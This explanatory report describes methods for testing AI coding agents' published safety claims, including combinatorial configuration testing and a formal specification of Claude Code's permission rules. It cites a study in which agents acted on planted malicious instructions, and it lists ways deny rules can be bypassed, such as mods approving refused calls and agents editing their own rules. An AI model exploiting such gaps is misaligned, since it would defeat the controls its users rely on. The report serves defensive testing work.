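Writing records by hand is slow, and several research groups have automated parts of the process. *SpecEval* (2025) has a language model write prompts that test each statement in a company's model specification. The company's own model answers the prompts, and a judge model decides whether each answer follows the statement. The test-writing model also rates its draft tests from 1 to 5 for how well they test the statement, and people review a small subset.

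Each result is then tied to a specific statement, but not to a specific version of the specification. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that OpenAI's specification is usually newer than its models, and that outsiders don't know which version the company used to train a given model. When a model violates a statement, they therefore can't tell whether training failed or the statement is newer than the model.

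Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, convert policies into logic first. They used 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model splits each clause into single prohibitions, so that a ban on distributing "drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. Each rule then becomes a formula of the form

∀x, y: Q(x, y) ⇒ Violation(R)

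which means that whenever the people or things x and y meet the conditions Q, someone has broken rule R. The software links the entities and actions in all the rules into a graph, follows random paths through it to find situations that involve several rules, and has a language model turn these into test prompts. Because each test keeps its connection to R, a tester can list the rules that have no test at all.

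A rule counts as covered once the software has produced one violating prompt for it, which is a low bar. Companies' usage policies are also a problematic source of rules, because they mainly tell customers what they may not do with a product. If a model helps a customer break one, that may be a serious safety problem, but the company has broken a promise only if it also said the model would refuse.

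Guarantees about agents often concern the order of events, which a rule about a single request can't express. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. They translate regulations on payments, health records and smart-home devices into two templates:

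¬((¬A) U B)  and  □(A → ◇B)

U means "until", □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some later point". The formula on the left forbids action B until check A has happened. The formula on the right requires that whenever A happens, B eventually follows.

Suppose an agent must verify a new user before granting access. If A is verification and B is granting access, the sequence "create user, verify, grant access" satisfies the left-hand formula, while "create user, grant access" violates it. The oracle is an ordinary program that reads the agent's list of actions, so it returns the same result every time and doesn't need a judge model.

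The formula can still be weaker than the sentence it translates. The hypothetical assistant's promise to ask before deleting files fits the same template, with A as the user's approval and B as a deletion. But once the user has approved one deletion, the formula permits all later ones, unless A and B also identify the file. Song and colleagues' software also discards any formula that refers to an action missing from the agent's tools. This removes checks that a language model has invented, but if a regulation requires a step the product has no tool for, the software drops that requirement from the tests when it should report a gap.

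The researchers built 240 tasks from these rules, checked them by hand and gave them to 13 models. The instructions described the job but left out the required safety steps, so the models had to infer them from the context. One oracle checked whether the job was done, and another checked whether the sequence of actions obeyed the rules. Larger models completed more of the jobs but often broke the rules in doing so. A test with only the first oracle would have recorded those runs as successes.

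### Vague wording and the incentive to promise less

Some sentences can't become testable claims because no result would contradict them. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude makes a "best-effort attempt" to apply a rule against reading a file to all the built-in tools that read files, including its search tools. If a search returns text from a forbidden file, Anthropic can reply that the attempt didn't succeed. For the same rules, the settings reference states that Claude Code "excludes matching files from file discovery and search results", which that search result would contradict. The tester should record both sentences and ask Anthropic which one it stands by.

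If a company writes in a help page that an assistant may act without approval "in limited situations", the exception has no boundary, and the company can say that any counterexample falls under it. An open-ended list causes a milder version of this problem. Anthropic exempts "some of Claude Code's own files" from the write block and gives examples. If Claude writes to one of Claude Code's own files that isn't among the examples, the tester can't tell whether the claim has failed. The word "may" also makes a claim untestable. For example, OpenAI's statement that it may notify parents is true whether or not it notifies them. In these cases the record should mark the claim as untestable and quote the wording responsible, so that the company can see what to clarify.

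Moshood and colleagues recommend that developers state safety claims in terms of behaviour outsiders can observe whenever possible. One objection is that a company that expects outsiders to test every sentence will write fewer sentences, or narrower ones. It might drop a useful description of an internal safeguard because nobody can check it, or replace "the model refuses" with "the model is designed to refuse". Companies have an incentive to react this way, but none of these studies measured whether they do.

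Narrowing a promise doesn't always make it worse. The sentence about Write, Edit and NotebookEdit covers less than "Claude cannot write outside your project" would, but the broader sentence would be false whenever Claude used a permitted shell command to write elsewhere. A careful reader of the narrow version can see that the shell needs a separate restriction. Removing statements that can't be tested would deprive readers of information, but a company can keep publishing them if it separates them from its commitments.

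If outsiders rank system cards by the share of claims that are testable, the GPT-5.5 card's 36% looks poor next to the 65% for Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI could raise its figure by deleting the 16 claims that failed the criteria. Deleting those claims would gain it nothing if outsiders instead listed important safety properties and counted how many had a testable claim.

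## Listing the configurations and choosing which to test

A claim that covers "all six permission modes" does not specify which surface, model and hosting provider to test with each mode. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Combinatorial testing, a long-established software engineering method, selects a small set of configurations in which every pair of setting values, or every group of three, occurs at least once.

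### Writing the configuration model

The tester starts with a configuration model, which lists the settings that could affect whether the claim holds, the possible values of each setting, and the combinations the product forbids. Suppose the claim is that Claude Code's deny rules block matching shell commands in every mode. A simplified model for one version of the program could have eight settings.

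| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Terminal, VS Code, desktop app, non-interactive run | 4 |
| Permission mode | Manual, acceptEdits, plan, auto, dontAsk, bypassPermissions | 6 |
| Model | Five models that the organisation allows | 5 |
| Hosting provider | Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft | 4 |
| Telemetry | On, off | 2 |
| Sandbox | On, off | 2 |
| Location of the deny rule | User, project or managed settings | 3 |
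| Conversation | New, resumed, copied from an earlier one | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 17,280 configurations. If each takes 15 minutes to test, one machine would need 180 days for all of them.

The changelog is a better place than the manual to find less obvious settings. When a fix mentions a particular provider or environment variable, that setting has already changed the program's behaviour at least once.

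Some settings have too many values to list, so the tester has to group values that should behave alike and pick a few from each group. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends at most eight to ten values per setting, chosen at the boundaries between groups and just on either side. The same method works for test inputs. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code always asks before running a shell command longer than 10,000 characters, so commands of 10,000 and 10,001 characters make better tests than two lengths picked at random.

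Auto mode supports fewer models on the three outside clouds than on Anthropic's own service. If it excluded one of the five models on all three clouds, 432 of the 17,280 configurations would be impossible. The tester can't just delete impossible configurations from a finished test set, because one of them may be the only test of some permitted pair. In an example from the NIST guide, Internet Explorer runs only on Windows. Deleting the tests that combine it with another operating system would also remove the only test of Red Hat Linux with the IPv6 network protocol. If the tester enters the restriction before generating the set, the software leaves out the impossible combinations and still covers every permitted pair. In that example, it needs nine tests instead of ten.

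A combination that the product is supposed to forbid should also have its own test. For example, administrators can block bypass-permissions mode with the `disableBypassPermissionsMode` setting, so a tester should try to start a session in that mode with the setting on and check that the attempt fails.

### How a covering array works

A covering array of strength t is a table with one column for each setting and one row for each configuration to test. Any t columns, taken together, contain every combination of their values at least once. With three two-valued settings there are eight configurations, but four are enough to cover every pair of values:

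| Row | Telemetry | Sandbox | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | New |
| 2 | On | Off | Resumed |
| 3 | Off | On | Resumed |
| 4 | Off | Off | New |

A simple "greedy" program can build this table. It lists the 12 pairs of values and starts with any configuration, such as row 1, which covers three of them. It then picks the configuration that covers the most remaining pairs, crosses those pairs off, and repeats until none are left. Rows 2, 3 and 4 each cover three new pairs, so the program finishes with four rows.

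Greedy choices can also make the table longer than necessary. After row 1, the configuration with telemetry off, the sandbox off and a resumed conversation covers three new pairs as well. If the program picks it, every later configuration can add at most two pairs, and the table ends up with five rows.

The eight-setting model has 361 pairs of values, and each configuration covers 28 of them. Covering every pair takes at least 30 configurations, because there are 30 combinations of mode and model and each configuration contains only one. Covering every triple takes at least 120, the number of combinations of surface, mode and model. Testers normally use a generator to choose the configurations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several, including ACTS, which NIST provides for free.

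NIST's standard illustration has ten on/off settings, which give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten settings, and each choice has eight combinations of values, which makes 960 triples. Each test covers 120 triples, so covering all 960 takes at least eight tests. The array that Kuhn and colleagues print uses 13 tests.

They also give a larger example with nine Android phone settings and 172,800 configurations. The table compares the size of the arrays their software generated with the theoretical minimum, and also gives the minimum for the eight-setting model.

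| Array covers every | Eight-setting model, minimum | Android, minimum | Android, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 30 | 25 | 29 |
| Triple | 120 | 100 | 137 |
| Group of four | 480 | 400 | 625 |
| Group of five | 1,440 | 1,600 | 2,532 |
| Group of six | 4,320 | 6,400 | 9,168 |

For n settings with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values in every group of t settings grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n. Covering larger groups or adding values therefore takes many more tests, but adding another setting takes few. For example, 34 on/off switches have about 17 billion combinations, yet 33 tests cover every combination of any three switches. A tester who is unsure whether a setting matters can usually include it without adding many tests.

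### How many conditions a fault usually needs

Covering pairs or triples is enough only if most faults need no more than two or three conditions to trigger them. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA scientific database for the number of conditions needed to trigger each fault, and compared the results with earlier studies. The NIST guide later collected figures for six kinds of software. Each row shows the percentage of faults that the given number of conditions, or fewer, could trigger.

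| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Covering every pair would have exposed 97% of the medical device faults but only 62% of those in network security. The row for TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, is less informative about natural faults because researchers planted the errors, as Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

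The other rows have weaknesses too. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. The browser and server reports sometimes left it unclear whether a condition was necessary, and the researchers counted it anyway, so some of the high counts may be too high. The data probably also underrepresent complex faults, since a fault that needs six conditions at once may never happen to anyone who would report it. Still, slides published by SBA Research (2019) add data from several more systems, and none of the failures involved more than six variables.

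The way programmers write code may explain the pattern. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74.1% depended on a single variable and 93.7% on one or two. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn built a model from assumptions about branches and about which combinations have already been tested, and it closely reproduced the observed distribution of faults.

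A coding agent's harness is also made of branching statements, so the pattern probably holds for enforced rules, but direct evidence is lacking. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and traced 37.3% to errors in APIs, integration or configuration. They didn't count how many conditions it took to trigger each bug, so the table can't yet include coding agents.

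The conditions in these studies include inputs as well as settings. Suppose a deny rule fails only when auto mode is on, the sandbox is disabled and the agent runs one unusual command. That fault has three conditions, but the configuration model includes only the first two. The tester has to run the same varied set of commands in every row of the array, or the third condition will never occur.

### Interactions in models and agents

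The argument from branching code doesn't extend to a trained model's behaviour. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that researchers have used combinatorial testing to generate varied inputs for neural networks, but not to predict how interactions change a network's behaviour. A few 2026 studies do compare combinations of settings directly.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 on/off combinations of five additions to a language model, including tools, memory and a prompt to reflect on its own work. With one small model and one set of questions, a formula that gave each addition a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. Adding a term for every pair of additions made the formula worse at predicting combinations it had not been fitted to. These results suggest the additions mostly acted separately, although 32 data points are too few to estimate so many terms well.

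The same additions had different effects on different models. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Someone who tested reflection on only one of them would have been wrong to assume the same effect on the other. These scores measure question answering, and the effects on safety properties might differ.

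*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash with either a neutral or a security-oriented system prompt, combined with either a neutral or a security-oriented user request. It measured recall, the share of target cases that the model detected.

| System prompt | Neutral request | Security-worded request |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-oriented | 98.5% | 85.7% |

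Security-oriented wording in the request raised recall by 14.6 points when the system prompt was neutral but lowered it by 12.8 points when the system prompt was also security-oriented, an interaction of −27.4 points. Either change helped on its own, so testing one at a time would have suggested using both.

The choice of harness also matters. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) ran all 20 combinations of four agent harnesses and five models on 328 tasks containing planted malicious instructions. The agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of the 6,560 runs, and the rate varied with the pairing of harness and model. Model and harness should therefore be separate columns in a configuration model, even when the company sells them as one product.

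### Why telemetry belongs on the list

The eight-setting model can also serve claims about which actions auto mode allows. A tester might be tempted to drop telemetry from it, since sending usage data to Anthropic seems to have nothing to do with permissions. But on 6 November 2026 Anthropic changed how auto mode works when telemetry or feature flags are off. (Feature flags are switches that a company can change remotely to turn parts of an installed program on or off.)

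In that situation, according to the changelog, "calls the server can't check are asked about or denied". Claude Code no longer falls back to its built-in classifier for these calls, unless the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0` to keep using it. The change also applies to copies that connect through an LLM gateway, a server an organisation puts between its staff and the model provider. According to Anthropic, nothing changes for Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry, the services through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude.

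Feature flags probably connect telemetry to permissions. Another entry from the same day lists turning telemetry off as one of the situations in which Claude Code doesn't fetch flags. Anthropic also added a variable that stops the fetching but leaves telemetry on, and every flag then takes its built-in default. Two copies with the same permission settings can therefore run different code if only one has telemetry turned off.

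The change appears only when the session is in auto mode, telemetry or flags are off, and the provider isn't one of the three clouds. An array that covers every pair of settings must include auto mode with telemetry off, but possibly only on Amazon's cloud, where nothing changed. Covering every triple ensures that this combination is also tested on Anthropic's own service. Even then, the tester will see the change only if Claude attempts an action that the server can't check.

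The changelog entry also shows that the eight-setting model has no value for gateways or for feature flags that are off while telemetry is on. Adding a fifth provider and a third telemetry value to cover these cases raises the number of configurations from 17,280 to 32,400. The minimum for pairs stays at 30, and the minimum for triples rises only from 120 to 150.

### What a covering array can miss

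An array covers only the settings that someone listed. The experiments in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) included a condition with no safety prompt, but the researchers' own software had added a directive to one model's otherwise empty system message. The experiments also used the provider's defaults for several settings that control how a model picks its words, and the researchers didn't record which revision of each model the provider was running. If the provider changed the defaults or the revision, anyone repeating the experiment could unknowingly test a different configuration.

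Developers can partly check for missing settings by measuring what share of the branches in their code the tests have run, as NIST advises. If an array covers every listed pair and some branches still haven't run, then either the list is missing a setting or value, or those branches run only when more than two conditions are met together. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the source code.

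The order and timing of events are another gap, which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo acknowledged in 2004. A Claude Code user can add a deny rule while Claude is working, and the rule now applies from Claude's next action. Before version 2.1.234, according to Anthropic, the rule did not apply until Claude had finished its turn. The settings are the same in both versions once the rule is in place, so an array that sets every rule before the session starts would not show the difference.

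Testers can choose which orders to test with a sequence covering array, a set of tests that together put any t events in every possible order. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used one to rearrange the four answer options in multiple-choice questions. Six arrangements, instead of all 24, were enough to put any three options in every order. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, often changed its answer when only the order changed. Testers could use the same method to order events in an agent's session, such as starting a subagent, changing mode and adding a rule. In *D. Richard Kuhn*, an interview with LogiGear Magazine, Kuhn said that the number of such tests grows with the logarithm of the number of events, while the number of possible orders grows with its factorial.

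Developers' own tests seem to be weak here too. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well existing tests of agent harnesses exercised the conditions in the code that depend on a model's output. Of the 98 conditions that coordinate an agent's steps, the tests tried every outcome for only 14 and never reached 62. The paper notes that such conditions often depend on earlier events in a session, which are hard to reproduce in a test.

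Some faults occur only when more conditions combine than the array covers. The loss of plan mode in resumed conversations required at least four conditions at once, and covering every combination of four in the eight-setting model takes at least 480 configurations. Even those might have missed the fault, because the model includes a session's current mode but not the mode in which the earlier conversation ended.

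Intermittent failures also undermine the method, because an array guarantees that a combination will be tested but not that the failure will occur during the test. If a pair of settings makes an agent misbehave in 5% of runs and appears in only one row, which the tester runs once, the test will miss the problem 95% of the time. Intermittent failures are also harder to trace to a cause. A tester can rule out a pair of values as the cause of a repeatable fault if the pair also appears in a passing row, but if the fault is intermittent, that row may have passed by luck.

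### Defaults, popular configurations and risky ones

Many testers will have time for only a few configurations, and the default is a natural first choice because it's easy to reproduce and widely used. But testers may learn little about one setup from the failures they find in another. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared the groups of failures that an automated search found in different agents. Among agents with the same model but different harnesses, four of the six pairs had no group of failures in common. The search adapted its tests to each agent, which may explain part of the difference.

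A company with usage data can test its most common configurations, which protects the most people per hour of work. Outsiders rarely have that data. Popularity is also a poor guide to harm, since an unusual configuration in a hospital could matter more than a common one on hobbyists' laptops.

Testing the riskiest configurations deals with that problem. For Claude Code, a tester would probably start with `bypassPermissions` mode and no sandbox, where the fewest other protections remain if a deny rule fails. But the tester has to guess which configurations are risky, and few people would have listed telemetry as a dangerous setting.

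Covering arrays don't depend on such guesses, but they give an unused configuration the same weight as one with a million users. Random selection has the same drawback and needs more tests. For ten settings with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues covered every three-way combination of values in 151 tests, while random selection needed more than 900.

A tester can combine these approaches by choosing the default, popular and risky configurations first, then using a generator to add configurations that cover the remaining pairs. NIST recommends measuring which combinations existing tests cover and then adding what is missing. In the eight-setting model, three hand-picked configurations cover at most 84 of the 361 pairs. ACTS can cover larger groups for some settings than for others, so a tester could cover every triple of mode, provider and telemetry values but only pairs of values for all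 other combinations of settings.

Published results should include the number of pairs or triples the tests covered, because simpler measures can mislead. For example, *AgentAssay* (2026) defines model coverage as the share of supported models that a developer has tested, so a developer who tested all five models only in Manual mode would score 100%.

How to divide test runs among configurations depends on the kind of guarantee. With time for 300 runs, a tester checking an enforced rule could try ten commands in each of 30 configurations, and even one command that got past a deny rule without explanation would be worth reporting. For a model's refusal rate, ten answers per configuration are too few to distinguish 95% from 99%, so the tester would do better to use the 300 runs on two or three configurations, chosen for how many people use them and how much harm a failure could do.

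## Writing a permission system as a formal specification

Testing ten commands in each of 30 configurations leaves almost every possible command untried. For an enforced rule, a tester can cover the rest by reasoning if the rule is written as a formal specification, which is a description exact enough for a person or a program to work out the result in every case. Claude Code's permission rules suit this method because Anthropic publishes the order in which the harness applies them.

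### The decision as a function

A tool call is one request from Claude to use a tool, for example to run `npm test` or edit a file. Let c be the call, m the permission mode, and R the deny, ask and allow rules in force. The decision is then a function d(R, m, c) with four possible results: Block, Run, Ask (the user decides) and Review (auto mode's classifier decides). Anthropic gives six steps for programs built on its Agent SDK. Slightly simplified, and with a prompt to the user in place of the developer's own approval code, they are:

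1. If a hook blocks the call, the result is Block.
2. If a deny rule matches, the result is Block.
3. If an ask rule matches, the result is Ask, except in dontAsk mode, where it is Block.
4. If the mode settles the call by itself, its result stands. BypassPermissions mode gives Run for almost everything. AcceptEdits and auto modes give Run for ordinary edits inside the working directories. Plan mode gives Block for edits until the user approves the plan.
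5. If an allow rule matches, or the call only reads, the result is Run.
6. Otherwise the result is Ask in Manual and acceptEdits modes, Review in auto mode and Block in dontAsk mode. Plan mode gives Review if auto mode is available and Ask if it isn't.

Anthropic's shorter summary, "deny, then ask, then allow", ranks the rules against each other but leaves out the mode. The mode comes before the allow rules, rather than last as a default for calls that no rule matches. If allow rules came first, a rule that allowed edits would let Claude change files in plan mode before the user had approved the plan. Anthropic documents a separate order for auto mode, with allow rules ahead of the automatic approval of ordinary edits. Swapping those two steps would change nothing, because both can only give Run.

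A hook can also return "allow", which may avoid a prompt to the user but doesn't skip the deny or ask rules. Because hooks run first, they receive calls in every mode. The developer's own approval code runs last, and never runs for calls that the mode or an allow rule has already approved. Anthropic therefore tells developers to use a hook for any check that must cover those calls.

The specification needs a date, as a claim record does. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed five steps, with no separate step for ask rules, but a warning further down the page placed those rules before the permission mode. A tester who copied only the list would have predicted that bypassPermissions mode ignores ask rules.

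### One rule set in six modes

Suppose R contains a deny rule for `Bash(git push *)`, an ask rule for `Bash(git clean *)` and an allow rule for `Bash(npm test)`. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and `*` stands for any text. The table applies d to five calls in a terminal session with auto mode available, no hooks and the sandbox off. The user has made bypass permissions available only in the last row.

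| Mode | `git push origin main` | `git clean -f` | `npm test` | Edit `src/app.js` | `make build` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Block | Ask | Run | Ask | Ask |
| acceptEdits | Block | Ask | Run | Run | Ask |
| plan | Block | Ask | Run | Block | Review |
| auto | Block | Ask | Run | Run | Review |
| dontAsk | Block | Block | Run | Block | Block |
| bypassPermissions | Block | Ask | Run | Run | Run |

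The modes don't form a scale from strict to loose. Auto mode looks looser than Manual here, but if the user adds a rule allowing every shell command, Manual mode would run `make build` without asking. In auto mode, the classifier would still review the command because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code drops allow rules that broad on entering the mode. A pass in one mode is therefore evidence about another only if the specification implies that the result carries over. It does for deny rules, because step 2 comes before the mode has any effect.

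### Two guarantees as invariants

An invariant is a statement that holds in every case the specification covers. Anthropic's promise that deny rules block in every mode becomes:

∀R, m, c: if a deny rule in R matches c, then d(R, m, c) = Block

Another property that administrators are likely to rely on is that adding a deny rule never permits more. Write R + r for R with a deny rule r added, and treat Block as the least permissive result:

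∀R, r, m, c: d(R + r, m, c) = d(R, m, c) or d(R + r, m, c) = Block

Both are easy to check on the example. The `git push` column is Block in all six modes. Adding a deny rule for `Bash(make *)` changes the last column to Block in all six modes and doesn't change the other 24 cells. In general, if the new rule matches the call, step 2 gives Block, unless a hook has already done so. If it doesn't match, every step gives the same result as before.

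That argument assumes that each rule matches independently of the others, which is false in Claude Code. A deny pattern that starts with `!` removes paths from earlier rules in the same list. In an example from Anthropic, `Read(*.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, and adding `Read(!sample.env)` after it makes files named `sample.env` readable again, so adding a deny rule can permit more. If `Read(!sample.env)` comes first, it has no effect, so R has to be an ordered list for each settings file.

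The invariant needs to be narrowed to two guarantees. Adding a deny rule without `!` never expands what is permitted, and a deny rule in one settings file never cancels a rule from another. Administrators can rely on the second guarantee because a project's own settings can't use `!` to undo an organisation's managed rule.

The promise that deny rules block in every mode also has exceptions. A mod is plugin code that can take part in permission decisions. Anthropic says that if a session has neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. With either of them, the deny rule holds by default, though the organisation can change that. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as using the login, even if the computer has one stored. Deny rules also can't block the `EndConversation` tool while Claude has any other tool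 left. The promise can therefore hold in every mode under one configuration and fail under another with different plugins or a different login.

A similar invariant for ask rules would be that a call matching an ask rule never runs without approval. This invariant can fail when Claude Code is set to run sandboxed commands without a prompt. In that setting, an ask rule for all of `Bash` no longer triggers prompts for sandboxed commands, except in plan mode, but a rule for only `Bash(git push *)` still does. A user who replaced the narrow rule with the broad one, expecting more prompts, could therefore get fewer.

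Other products aren't designed to have this property. Docker's *Permissions*, the manual page for the company's agent software, gives the order as deny, then allow, then ask. An organisation that allows every shell command but wants to confirm each push would be prompted before a push in Claude Code but not in Docker's software, even though the two rule sets could look almost identical.

The function d also can't represent some failures that happen over time. It takes the mode as given, so it misses the earlier case in which denying the tool that presents plans stops Claude Code from restoring plan mode. To catch that failure, the specification has to include events such as closing and resuming a conversation, and describe how each one changes the mode.

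### What it means for a rule to match

Claude Code once had a fault in which WebFetch deny rules with a wildcard never matched a subdomain. The fault did not violate the invariant about deny rules, because that invariant applies only when a rule matches. If a tester defines "matches" as whatever the code does, a deny rule that does nothing will pass the test. The specification therefore needs its own definition of matching, taken from the documentation, and that definition is longer than the six steps.

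The specification needs separate definitions of a match for allow rules and deny rules, because Claude Code often matches them differently. When Claude requests a file through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), Anthropic explains that an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link's path and the target's path, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. When several shell commands appear on one line, a deny rule applies if it matches any of them, but Claude Code runs the line without a prompt only if every command qualifies to run without one. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the top-level `src` directory, but a deny rule for `src/**` covers every `src` directory below the current one. All three differences favour blocking or asking, so a tester who used the allow definition for deny rules would report correct blocks as faults.

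A rule's meaning also depends on which settings file contains it. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a project's settings protects the project's own `secrets` directory. In the user's personal settings, the same rule protects a directory inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's secrets readable. Claude Code also accepts path rules for some tools but never applies them. A deny rule for `Grep(docs/**)` doesn't stop the Grep tool from searching `docs`, because Claude Code checks searches against `Read` rules. A user who wrote any of these rules by mistake would lack the protection they wanted, even with a valid settings file and a correct decision function.

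### Searching every case with a solver

The order of the six steps is simple enough to check by brute force. A call can match any combination of deny, ask and allow rules, including none, which gives eight combinations. With three kinds of call (reads, edits and everything else) and six modes, there are 144 cases. A deny rule matches in 72 of them, and a short program can confirm that d gives Block in all 72.

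Commands and file paths are strings of text, and there is no end to them, so brute force fails once the question is about particular rules. An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") can still answer many such questions. It takes a logical formula whose variables may be numbers or strings, and looks for values that make the formula true. To check an invariant, the tester gives it the opposite:

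a deny rule in R matches c, and d(R, m, c) ≠ Block

If the solver finds values for R, m and c, the tester can try that counterexample on the real product. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the invariant holds in every case the formula describes. The solver can also run out of time and return neither answer. A tester who adds mods and logins to the formula should get the exception above as a counterexample: a matching deny rule, a mod that approves the call, no managed settings and no organisational login.

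The same method can compare two rules. Anthropic points out that `Bash(ls *)`, with a space, doesn't match `lsof`, a different program, while `Bash(ls*)` does. A solver could return `lsof` as an example of a command that only the second rule matches. It would also prove that no command matches only the first, so the second rule is strictly broader. An administrator could compare last week's settings with today's in the same way to check whether a change had loosened anything.

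Amazon has used this method on its cloud customers' access policies for years. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe the tool, called Zelkova. An Amazon access policy allows a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. Zelkova translates a policy into a formula P(x), where x is a request with its sender, action, resource and circumstances. To find out whether P permits anything that a second policy Q forbids, a solver searches for a request x that satisfies

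P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x)

If Q permits only requests from inside a company's network and the solver proves that no such x exists, then P never permits a request from outside it. Amazon uses these checks, for example, to warn customers whose stored files are open to the public. By 2022 Amazon was running so many of them that Neha Rungta of Amazon titled a paper about them *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*.

Each of those proofs is about one customer's policy and depends on a correct translation into logic. It doesn't establish that Amazon's servers apply the policy correctly.

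Cedar, a newer language from Amazon, comes with proofs about the language itself. Developers use it to write "permit" and "forbid" policies for their applications. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization*, describe a model of Cedar written in Lean, a programming language whose proof assistant checks every step of a proof. They proved that a request succeeds only if some permit policy applies, and that an applicable forbid policy always overrides every permit. The second result corresponds to the invariant about deny rules and holds for every possible Cedar policy. They also proved that a policy that passes Cedar's validator can't cause certain kinds of error when it runs. The proofs concern the Lean model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust, which Cedar's developers check against the model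 by random testing.

### Why some permission questions have no general answer

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program, including a solver, can settle every question about access. They represented a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or process has over the object. A system also has a fixed list of commands that add or remove rights, rows and columns, such as "if a process owns a file, it may give another process the right to read it".

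"Protection in Operating Systems" defines a leak as a given right being put into a cell of the access matrix that didn't have it before. Its safety question is whether some sequence of commands could cause a leak, and it proves that no algorithm can answer this correctly for all systems.

The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a process, and that process's rights over itself record the symbol on the square. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out a single move of the machine, and creating a process adds a square to the tape. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it reaches its final state, none can decide for every permission system whether a right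 leaks.

The result depends on commands that can both create things and make several changes at once. The same paper shows that an algorithm can always answer the question if each command makes only one change.

Zelkova and Cedar avoid the problem by analyzing how a fixed set of policies handles a single request, so they don't have to account for sequences of commands that change the table. Cedar also has no loops, and its designers limited its features so that they could translate policies into logic exactly. Claude Code's wildcard patterns are similarly simple. For patterns made only of literal text and `*`, an algorithm can always decide whether one covers everything that another does.

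The 1976 result matters again if an agent can change its own rules. Anthropic treats `.claude`, the directory that holds a project's settings, as a protected path. Manual and acceptEdits modes prompt the user before Claude writes there, auto mode sends the write to the classifier, dontAsk mode blocks it, and bypassPermissions mode allows it. In bypassPermissions mode, R may therefore change, and a proof about d under the current rules covers later calls only if something else, such as managed settings, keeps the rules fixed.

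### A proof about text is not a proof about effects

Even a complete proof about d would cover only the information d receives, which for a shell command is mostly the command's text. Claude Code analyzes that text to some extent, splitting compound commands into parts and ignoring certain prefixes, such as `timeout 30`, that only run another command. But the same program can start in other ways, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

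The effect of a command also depends on the state of the computer. The rule `Bash(npm test)` allows only that exact command, which runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests. If a colleague changes the definition, the same rule allows a different program. The hypothetical assistant's harness missed the clean-up script for the same reason. Better matching can't completely solve this problem, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether an arbitrary program will ever write to a given file, just as none can determine in every case whether rights will leak.

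A sandbox avoids the question by acting at the moment of the write. The operating system refuses access to anything outside the permitted files, whichever program tries. If W is the set of places where writing is permitted and s is the state of the computer, the guarantee becomes

∀c, s: every file that c writes when run in state s is in W

This is a statement about effects, and nobody has to predict what the command will do. Slides from UT Austin describe the distinction as one between what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Permission rules for shell commands work reasonably well for deciding when the agent must ask. Restricting what it can touch requires a limit that holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

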